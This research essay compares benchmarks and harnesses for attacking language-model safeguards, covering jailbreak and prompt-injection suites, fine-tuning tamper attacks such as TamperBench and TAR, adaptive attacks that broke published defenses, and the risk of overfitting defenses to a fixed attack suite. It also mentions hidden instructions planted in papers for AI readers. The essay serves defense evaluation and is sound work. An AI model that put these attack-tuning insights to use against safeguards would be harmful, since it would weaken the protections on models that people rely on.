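Tools that automatically turn papers into working attacks create two risks. They are useful to attackers too, and the papers and code can contain hidden instructions aimed at the language models that read them. Fang and colleagues acknowledge both risks and leave stronger protection against hidden instructions to future work.

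### From many attacks to one score

Running thirty attacks on a model produces thirty success rates, and authors usually want to report one. With $s(a, x_i)$ again equal to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the three common summaries always fall in the same order:

$$\underbrace{\operatorname*{mean}_{a}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{i}\ s(a,x_i)}_{\text{average attack}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\max_{a}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{i}\ s(a,x_i)}_{\text{best single attack}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\operatorname*{mean}_{i}\ \max_{a}\ s(a,x_i)}_{\text{best attack per request}}$$

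If two attacks each break a different half of the requests, the three figures are 50%, 50% and 100%. Adding a third attack that never works lowers the average to 33%, even though the model hasn't changed. Anyone can lower the average by adding weak attacks to the suite, whereas adding attacks can only raise the other two figures or leave them unchanged.

The differences are just as large with real models. Fang and colleagues ran their 30 modules on ten models, using the same requests and judge for each. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had a mean ASR of 29.5%, but six attacks never worked on it and the strongest worked 94% of the time. On gpt-oss-120b, the mean was 9.1% and half of the attacks failed every time, but one attack reached 82% and another 51%. An attacker who can try every attack on gpt-oss-120b would therefore succeed on at least 82% of the requests, and possibly on as many as 100%, depending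 on how often the other attacks work where the strongest one failed.

The worst-case score in *TamperBench* comes from the single most effective attack, which is graded on a scale rather than marked as a success or failure. It may therefore understate what someone with several altered copies of a model could do. The choice between average and worst-case scores also affects smaller comparisons. Further training after the base stage lowered Qwen3-4B's malicious average from 0.84 to 0.76 but its worst case only from 0.89 to 0.85, so the apparent benefit is half as large by the worst-case measure.

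Reporting the best attack per request can inflate the ASR, because the judge's false alarms add up over attacks as they do over repeated attempts. Suppose that a model resists nine attacks completely, and that the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers, independently each time. Each attack would show an ASR of about 5%, but the best attack per request would give $1 - 0.95^9$, or about 37%, even though the true rate is zero. If authors publish whether each attack succeeded on each request, readers can calculate all three summaries.

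### What a harness fixes

The table shows how the three harnesses from 2026 divide up the work.

| | *TamperBench* | Dahlgren and Muhamed | Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | Weights, or the prompt's internal representation | Weights | Prompt |
| Attacks | 9 | 4 | 30 |
| Search for good settings | 40 trials per model for 8 attacks | None | None beyond each paper's own settings |
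| Measure of harm | StrongREJECT | Hazardous-knowledge questions | GPT-4o as judge |
| Summary | Best single attack, and average | Area under a curve | Success rate for each attack and model |

Each of the three harnesses runs the same attack code on every model and scores the results the same way. They differ most in how much effort they put into searching for attack settings. *TamperBench* gives every model the same number of trials, which is fair in one sense but doesn't guarantee equally good attacks. If a defense makes training unstable, an attack may work only within a narrow range of settings, which 40 trials could miss.

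Fang and colleagues ran each attack with the budget specified in its own paper, and some attacks use far more text per request than others. The results therefore show how the attacks perform as published, but not which is most efficient. Neither approach is wrong, but researchers who write only "we ran the standard suite" haven't stated their attack budget.

A harness can run only the attacks that people have added to it. The nine attacks in the *TamperBench* results don't include pruning, fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, or the permanent edit to internal representations that Kuo and colleagues used against SEAM. A model could do well on all nine and still fail against any of these, or against an attack designed for its particular defense, as Qi and colleagues did for TAR. Once someone has written such an attack, a harness makes it easy to reuse. A team with a new defense can run the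 nine, write a tenth against its own method, and use the software to run 40 trials of it, as with the others.

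## Whether a fixed attack suite invites overfitting

When every team reports a score from the same harness, anyone who wants to publish a defense has a reason to make that score look good. If the nine attacks in *TamperBench* became the standard test of tamper resistance, developers might produce models that resist those nine attacks and little else. This would be a form of overfitting, in which a model does well on the examples used to build it (here, the attacks) and badly on new ones.

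### Why a suite can refute a claim but not confirm it

Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the attacks in the suite and $\mathcal{A}$ the larger set that the threat model permits. The measured durability is again an upper limit on the real one:

$$D_{\mathcal{S}}(M) = 1 - \max_{a \in \mathcal{S}} \mathrm{ASR}_J(a, M) \;\ge\; D(M).$$

Suppose a team claims a durability of at least 0.9. A score of 0.6 on the suite refutes the claim, whatever other attacks exist, provided the successful attack stayed within the threat model and the judge scored it correctly. A score of 0.95 leaves the claim open, because the true figure could be anything from 0 to 0.95.

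The inequality holds for any limited list of attacks, so it isn't by itself an objection to sharing one. Any objection depends on the gap $G = D_{\mathcal{S}} - D$. A suite that overstated every model's durability by five points would still rank the models correctly. Overfitting widens the gap because it raises the suite score while raising real durability less or not at all.

### Training on the attacks and selecting by the score

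The most direct way to overfit to a fixed suite is to train on its attacks. Developers may do this in good faith, reasonably hoping that a model will learn something general from known attacks. Nasr and colleagues retested three defenses trained this way, and none generalized as hoped. One of them, MetaSecAlign, had an attack success rate of 2% on a fixed set of prompt injections and 96% against an attack that adapted to it. For another, Circuit Breakers, the rate reached 100%.

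Adversarial training computes new attacks against the current model throughout training instead of reusing a stored collection. According to Nasr and colleagues, it is the only form of training on attacks that has made image classifiers meaningfully robust, and only against the kind of attack used in training.

The attack used in training also has to be strong. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) tested an image defense combined with adversarial training. The defense kept 32% accuracy under attack, whereas adversarial training alone gives over 40%. Tramèr and colleagues think the training attack was probably too weak to find the worst cases. TAR may have had a similar problem, since it trained against fresh attacks in every round but failed against an attack with a gentler learning-rate schedule.

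A team can also overfit without training on any attack. It might build twenty versions of a defense, run the suite on each and publish the one with the best score. The suite score is the sum of real durability and the gap, so choosing the highest score favors versions with a large gap as well as versions that are really durable. If the two vary independently and roughly follow bell curves, the share of a version's advantage that is real is, on average,

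$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(D)}{\mathrm{Var}(D) + \mathrm{Var}(G)}.$$

Suppose that real durability varies between versions with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the gap between suite score and real durability varies with a standard deviation of 6. Real durability then accounts for 4/40 of the variance in scores, so a version that scores ten points above average is only about one point more durable than average. With the two standard deviations reversed, it would be about nine points more durable. Selecting by suite score therefore works well if the suite misses about the same amount on every design, but badly if it happens to miss much more on some designs than on others.

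A field can overfit to a fixed attack suite without anyone intending it, for example when twenty teams each try one idea and conferences accept the one with the best suite score. This is harder to detect than training on the suite, because each team can truthfully say that it never trained on it.

### What a shared suite did for image classifiers

The best evidence for shared suites comes from research on image classifiers. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that even papers trying to follow the 2019 checklist could get their evaluations wrong, and blamed the lack of a protocol that worked without tuning for every new defense. They introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with no settings for the user to choose. Three use gradients in different ways, and the fourth searches at random using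 only the classifier's output scores. An image counts as broken if any attack succeeds on it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 models from recent papers. They measured robust accuracy, the share of images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. For 48 of the models, it was lower than the original papers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. One classifier of handwritten digits fell from a reported 64% to 0%. The remaining model came within 0.03 points of its published figure, which was obtained with an attack that required much more computation. Nine further tests, on defenses with a random component, also all gave lower figures than the original papers.

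Using several different attacks helped a great deal. On one model, accuracy was 89% under the first gradient attack but zero under each of the other two, so someone who ran only the first could have reported an excellent defense.

These results show that a common suite can expose many false claims with little effort, without anyone designing an attack for a particular defense. But the defenses were older than the suite, so their designers couldn't have trained on it or used it to choose between versions. We therefore can't infer from the 2020 figures what happens once designers optimize their defenses to pass a suite.

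Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, and invited outsiders to submit adaptive attacks "to prevent overadaptation of new defenses to AutoAttack". They excluded classifiers that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or solve an optimization problem for each image, because such designs often make standard attacks fail without making the classifier much more robust. These exclusions keep the gap described above from varying much, but they also shut out some ideas that might work.

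AutoAttack still overestimated the robustness of one entry. Its designers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, and AutoAttack measured 18.5%. But the random search had done much better than the gradient attacks, which usually means that the gradient attacks are failing. Croce and colleagues then ran the random search from 30 starting points instead of one, and the accuracy fell to 7.4%. The standard suite had found about three-quarters of the overstatement. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever random search lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks.

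The leaderboard also lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model. For the top three models in the published table, this differs from the AutoAttack figure by at most 0.06 points. That is encouraging but weak evidence against overfitting, because the lower figures came from the models' own designers, who had added one more standard attack. It is more reassuring that the best entries were all variants of adversarial training, which had survived years of attempts to break it, rather than tricks that worked only against AutoAttack.

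Researchers still rely on both tools. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes AutoAttack as a popular response to the 2019 checklist. A fixed suite can supply the diverse attacks and convergence checks on the checklist, but not the adaptive attacks.

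### Defenses that needed their own attacks

Tramèr and colleagues make the strongest case against relying on a suite. They chose thirteen defenses from three leading conferences to represent a variety of ideas, and got past all of them. Nearly all of the thirteen papers had used adaptive attacks, as was advised at the time, compared with about a third of defense papers in 2018 and almost none in 2017. But many authors had reused an attack designed for an earlier defense without changing it to suit their own.

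The mistakes could be subtle. One defense has a separate detector for each category of image, and rejects an image if the detector for the predicted category gives it a low score. The paper proposing the defense included an adaptive attack, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected the defense to be robust. But the attack tried to raise the scores from the detectors for all the incorrect categories, when it needed to fool only one. When Tramèr and colleagues targeted one category at a time, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. A general-purpose suite is unlikely to include this correction, because the correction depends on how this defense uses its detectors.

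They used only well-known techniques, but no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defenses. They conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. They also propose, as an informal theorem, that for any attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it. They consider such a defense generally uninteresting, but a team that chooses designs by their suite score may arrive at one without noticing.

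*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that a simple detector caught nearly all the images altered by AutoAttack, while other existing attacks got past it more often. The paper concludes that AutoAttack's standard setting is unrealistically strong, since it changes images in ways that are easy to spot. The result also shows that a defense can be nearly perfect against a suite and worse against attacks outside it.

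It is hard to say how often this happens, because only four of the thirteen defenses were also in Croce and Hein's tests, and AutoAttack can't run directly on many of the others. On two of those four, AutoAttack succeeded only partly, while the hand-designed attacks succeeded completely. This pattern resembles the RobustBench entry, in which the suite found much of the overstatement and a specialist found more.

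A fixed suite sometimes misses most of a defense's weaknesses. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) retested a defense that feeds a network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from several of the network's layers. The table shows the defense's robust accuracy on 100 images from each of two standard collections as the researchers improved one line of attack.

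| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Standard gradient attack with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Same, computed on a copy without the defense's special voting rule | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Same, averaging over the defense's randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Same, with more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Even the plain gradient attack did better than AutoAttack, probably because its extra steps helped it handle the randomness. The largest single improvement on CIFAR-10 came from removing the voting rule while computing the attack, which required examining how the defense worked.

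This doesn't show that the designers overfitted to AutoAttack. Nothing in the retest suggests that they trained on it or used it to choose their design, and RobustBench would have excluded the defense because it is randomized. A large gap can also arise because a suite is poorly suited to a new kind of defense. A developer who trusted the 61.8% would be misled either way, but the remedy is different. An attack designed for the defense helped here, and protecting the suite from misuse would not have.

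### Twelve defenses for language models

Nasr and colleagues argue that language model researchers have forgotten these lessons. They write that most papers on prompt attacks and prompt injections test a defense on a fixed set of old attack prompts, or run a general-purpose attack with little computation. In October 2025 they retested 12 defenses, adapting their attacks to each one and using far more computation. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defenses, but under the adaptive attacks, the rates for most were above 90%.

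Overfitting explains only part of this change. Two of the defenses only rearrange or mark the prompt text and involve no training, yet their ASRs rose from as low as 1% on a fixed set of attacks to above 95% in the retest. The simplest explanation is that the fixed attacks were weak. The new attacks also had larger budgets and sometimes better information. Full knowledge of the MELON defense, for example, raised the ASR from 76% to 95%. The study wasn't designed to separate these causes.

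The clearest sign of overfitting comes from RPO, a defense that uses an automated search to write a protective instruction. The search tunes the instruction on previously generated attacks and on new ones from existing automated methods. Two adaptive attacks succeeded against it 98% and 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues found that the types of attack that worked were not measurably different whether a model had RPO, one of the two simpler prompt defenses, or no defense. So the search had produced an instruction that stopped a particular collection of attacks and gave almost no wider protection.

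They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defenses. On a selected subset of cases, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human testers collectively succeeded 100% of the time. A case counted as a human success if any tester succeeded, so the result is weak evidence of how a typical tester would do. But it does show that working attacks existed in the 31% of cases where the search found none. If this subset had been a benchmark scored only by automated search, nearly a third of its cases would have looked safe.

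These 12 defenses all deal with text that a model receives, not with changes to its weights, so the same percentages may not apply to tampering. But the inequality and the reasons for tuning a defense to a public score apply to both.

### Tuning a defense inside *TamperBench*

*TamperBench* contains an experiment that resembles the second route to overfitting. The team had already found that defenses with their default settings largely failed. Some of these defenses had assumed weaker attackers, so the team designed a weaker attack. It uses low-rank adaptation, at most 64 training steps and data of which only 2% is harmful. They then worked in this order:

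1. They ran 40 trials of the weak attack on the undefended model to find its most harmful settings.
2. They held those settings fixed and searched for the defense settings that left the attacked model least harmful.
3. They searched again for the best settings of both the weak and the strong attack, this time against the tuned defense.

They did this for Booster, which trains a model to weaken the effect of harmful fine-tuning, and for a version of TAR, on three models each. The table gives their reported improvements as StrongREJECT scores after the weak attack.

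| Defense and model | Before tuning the defense | After tuning the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Booster, Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Booster, Llama-3-8B | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| TAR, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.22 |

Under the strong attack, every defense scored at least 0.82, whether the team had tuned it or not. (The wording leaves some doubt about whether the figures before tuning describe each defense with its default settings or the model with no defense at all. The comparison between the weak and the strong attack is the same either way.)

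Booster seems to have gained real resistance to a small family of attacks, those that use low-rank adaptation within 64 steps and with 2% harmful data. In the third step, a new 40-trial search over the weak attack's settings left the score at 0.07. If Booster had learned to resist only the one attack held fixed during tuning, that search should have found settings that defeated it. The gap between 0.07 against one attack and at least 0.82 against another is therefore less convincing as evidence of overfitting.

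The failure under the strong attack shows how narrow that family is. The strong attack used the same method but allowed more steps and more harmful data. Since both limits changed together, we can't tell which one mattered. Someone who has downloaded the weights can ignore both, so the 0.07 is almost irrelevant for an open-weight release. It could matter to a company that sells fine-tuning, limits the length of each run and screens the data well enough to keep out most harmful examples.

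There are other reasons for caution. Booster on Qwen3-8B was the best of six combinations, and its gain on Llama-3-8B was much smaller, a drop from 0.56 to 0.41. The team used the StrongREJECT score both to choose the defense settings and to report the result, so some of the gain could be specific to that measure. Forty trials might have missed a successful setting. Since both attacks were forms of low-rank adaptation, the experiment doesn't show how the tuned defense would handle a different method on the same small budget.

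That last test, fine-tuning all the weights for 64 steps with 2% harmful data, would be the most informative next step. If the score stayed near 0.07, Booster would have a defense against small attacks in general. If it rose to 0.5, the tuning would have fitted the defense to low-rank adaptation. Tests between the weak and strong limits would also show whether the protection fades gradually or stops just beyond the budget used for tuning.

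On the present evidence, I think this is mostly a real gain within a narrow threat model, not overfitting. Reporting the 0.07 as a measure of tamper resistance without stating the limits would be misleading. Tuning also made the defense less harmful to general ability in five of the six combinations, a benefit unrelated to the attack. For Booster on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the loss on MMLU-Pro shrank from 14 points to 8.

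The same software makes it easy to try many defense settings and keep the one with the best score, which is how the second route works. The new search in the third step is a safeguard that takes little effort. Any team that tunes a defense against a suite can rerun the attack search afterwards and report the result.

### Remedies and what they cost

**A required adaptive attack.** Authors could be required to submit at least one attack designed for their own defense alongside the suite's results. Designing one would mainly take skilled people's time. Image researchers had come close to this practice by 2020, and all thirteen of the defenses that Tramèr and colleagues examined still failed. A requirement can't ensure that the attack is a good one, and people who have spent a year on a defense may not try very hard to break it.

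Evaluators can catch some weak attacks by testing them on a model known to be vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues used an existing method to modify a defended classifier so that every image has a successful attack nearby. The attack code from the defense's original evaluation found one only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to support any claim of robustness. A similar test should be possible for tampering. A tester could build a model with the same defense and a known weakness, then check that the attack finds the weakness.

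Nasr and colleagues point out that the designers of a defense are often in the best position to find its weaknesses. It is therefore worth requiring them to try an adaptive attack, even though a failed one proves little. But readers can't tell a serious attempt from a token one unless the designers report what they tried and why they think it failed.

A suite's organizers could keep some attacks secret and report only the scores, which would prevent direct training on those attacks. AutoAttack, RobustBench and TamperBench all publish their attack code, so none of them tests this idea. HarmBench reserves some harmful requests for the final test, but its attacks are public.

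If the attacks were secret, a trusted organization would have to run every test, and outsiders couldn't check its results or learn from its attacks. Secrecy also wouldn't stop the second route to overfitting, because a team that can submit twenty versions and see twenty scores can still choose the one that happens to do best. The organizers would therefore have to limit submissions. And if the hidden attacks resemble the public ones, they will miss the same weaknesses.

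Open-weight models offer an easier substitute, because a released model can't change. Any attack invented after the release was effectively withheld from the model's designers. Testers can run new attacks on old models to see whether the protection holds. Kuo and colleagues ran a similar test on their own versions of TAR and SEAM, but with attacks that were already well known. The results of such tests, however, come too late to prevent the release.

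RobustBench promised to replace AutoAttack if a new standard attack consistently did better with similar compute. In 2026, *VanillaBench* still describes RobustBench as a leaderboard of models tested with AutoAttack. Either no new attack has been clearly better across many models, or an established standard is hard to change.

When a suite adds attacks, old and new scores aren't comparable unless someone reruns the old models. In *TamperBench*, running one new fine-tuning attack on all 21 models, with the usual 40 trials each, would take 840 runs. Automated tools such as Jailbreak Foundry make attacks easier to write but don't reduce the work of running them. RobustBench's extra column takes less work to update, because one person can lower one model's figure without rerunning the rest, but models that attract more attention will look worse than models nobody has examined.

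Nasr and colleagues ran a competition in which human testers found weaknesses that automated search missed. But they warn that large-scale human testing is expensive and that testers differ in skill, so two rounds may give different results. Human testing is therefore better for finding weaknesses than for ranking defenses.

Testing a new idea for a tampering attack usually requires a training run, so a crowd of volunteers is less practical. A few specialists may be more useful, since they can study why an attack failed, as Qi and colleagues did with TAR.

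**Second-party re-evaluation** has the best record of the five remedies. It exposed the problems with TAR, RepNoise, the 13 image defenses and the 12 language model defenses. People who didn't build a defense have more reason to break it and no reason to stop when it scores well on the suite.

Too few people test defenses that others have published. The website RobustML collected claims about image defenses and relied entirely on volunteers to test them. Croce and colleagues report that submissions were too rare to show the state of the art. Testers also need the authors' help. Several authors didn't reply to Croce and Hein or couldn't provide models or code. Zhang and colleagues had to train the defense they were testing themselves, because its designers hadn't released the larger models behind some of their best results.

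Re-evaluators make mistakes too. The first version of the retest by Zhang and colleagues had a bug that allowed changes ten times as large as the defense's threat model permitted. Those attacks lay outside $\mathcal{A}$, so they did not refute the defense's claim. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's designers, found the bug. The corrected attack still reduced the accuracy to 11% and 14%. Zhang's team now saves the altered images and checks them with a separate program.

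Claims about tampering need the same kind of check, but the evidence is harder to share. Publishing an altered image of a cat does no harm, whereas publishing a successfully tampered model would give everyone a copy without safeguards. Re-evaluators can instead publish their settings and scores, and let the original authors test the altered weights privately.
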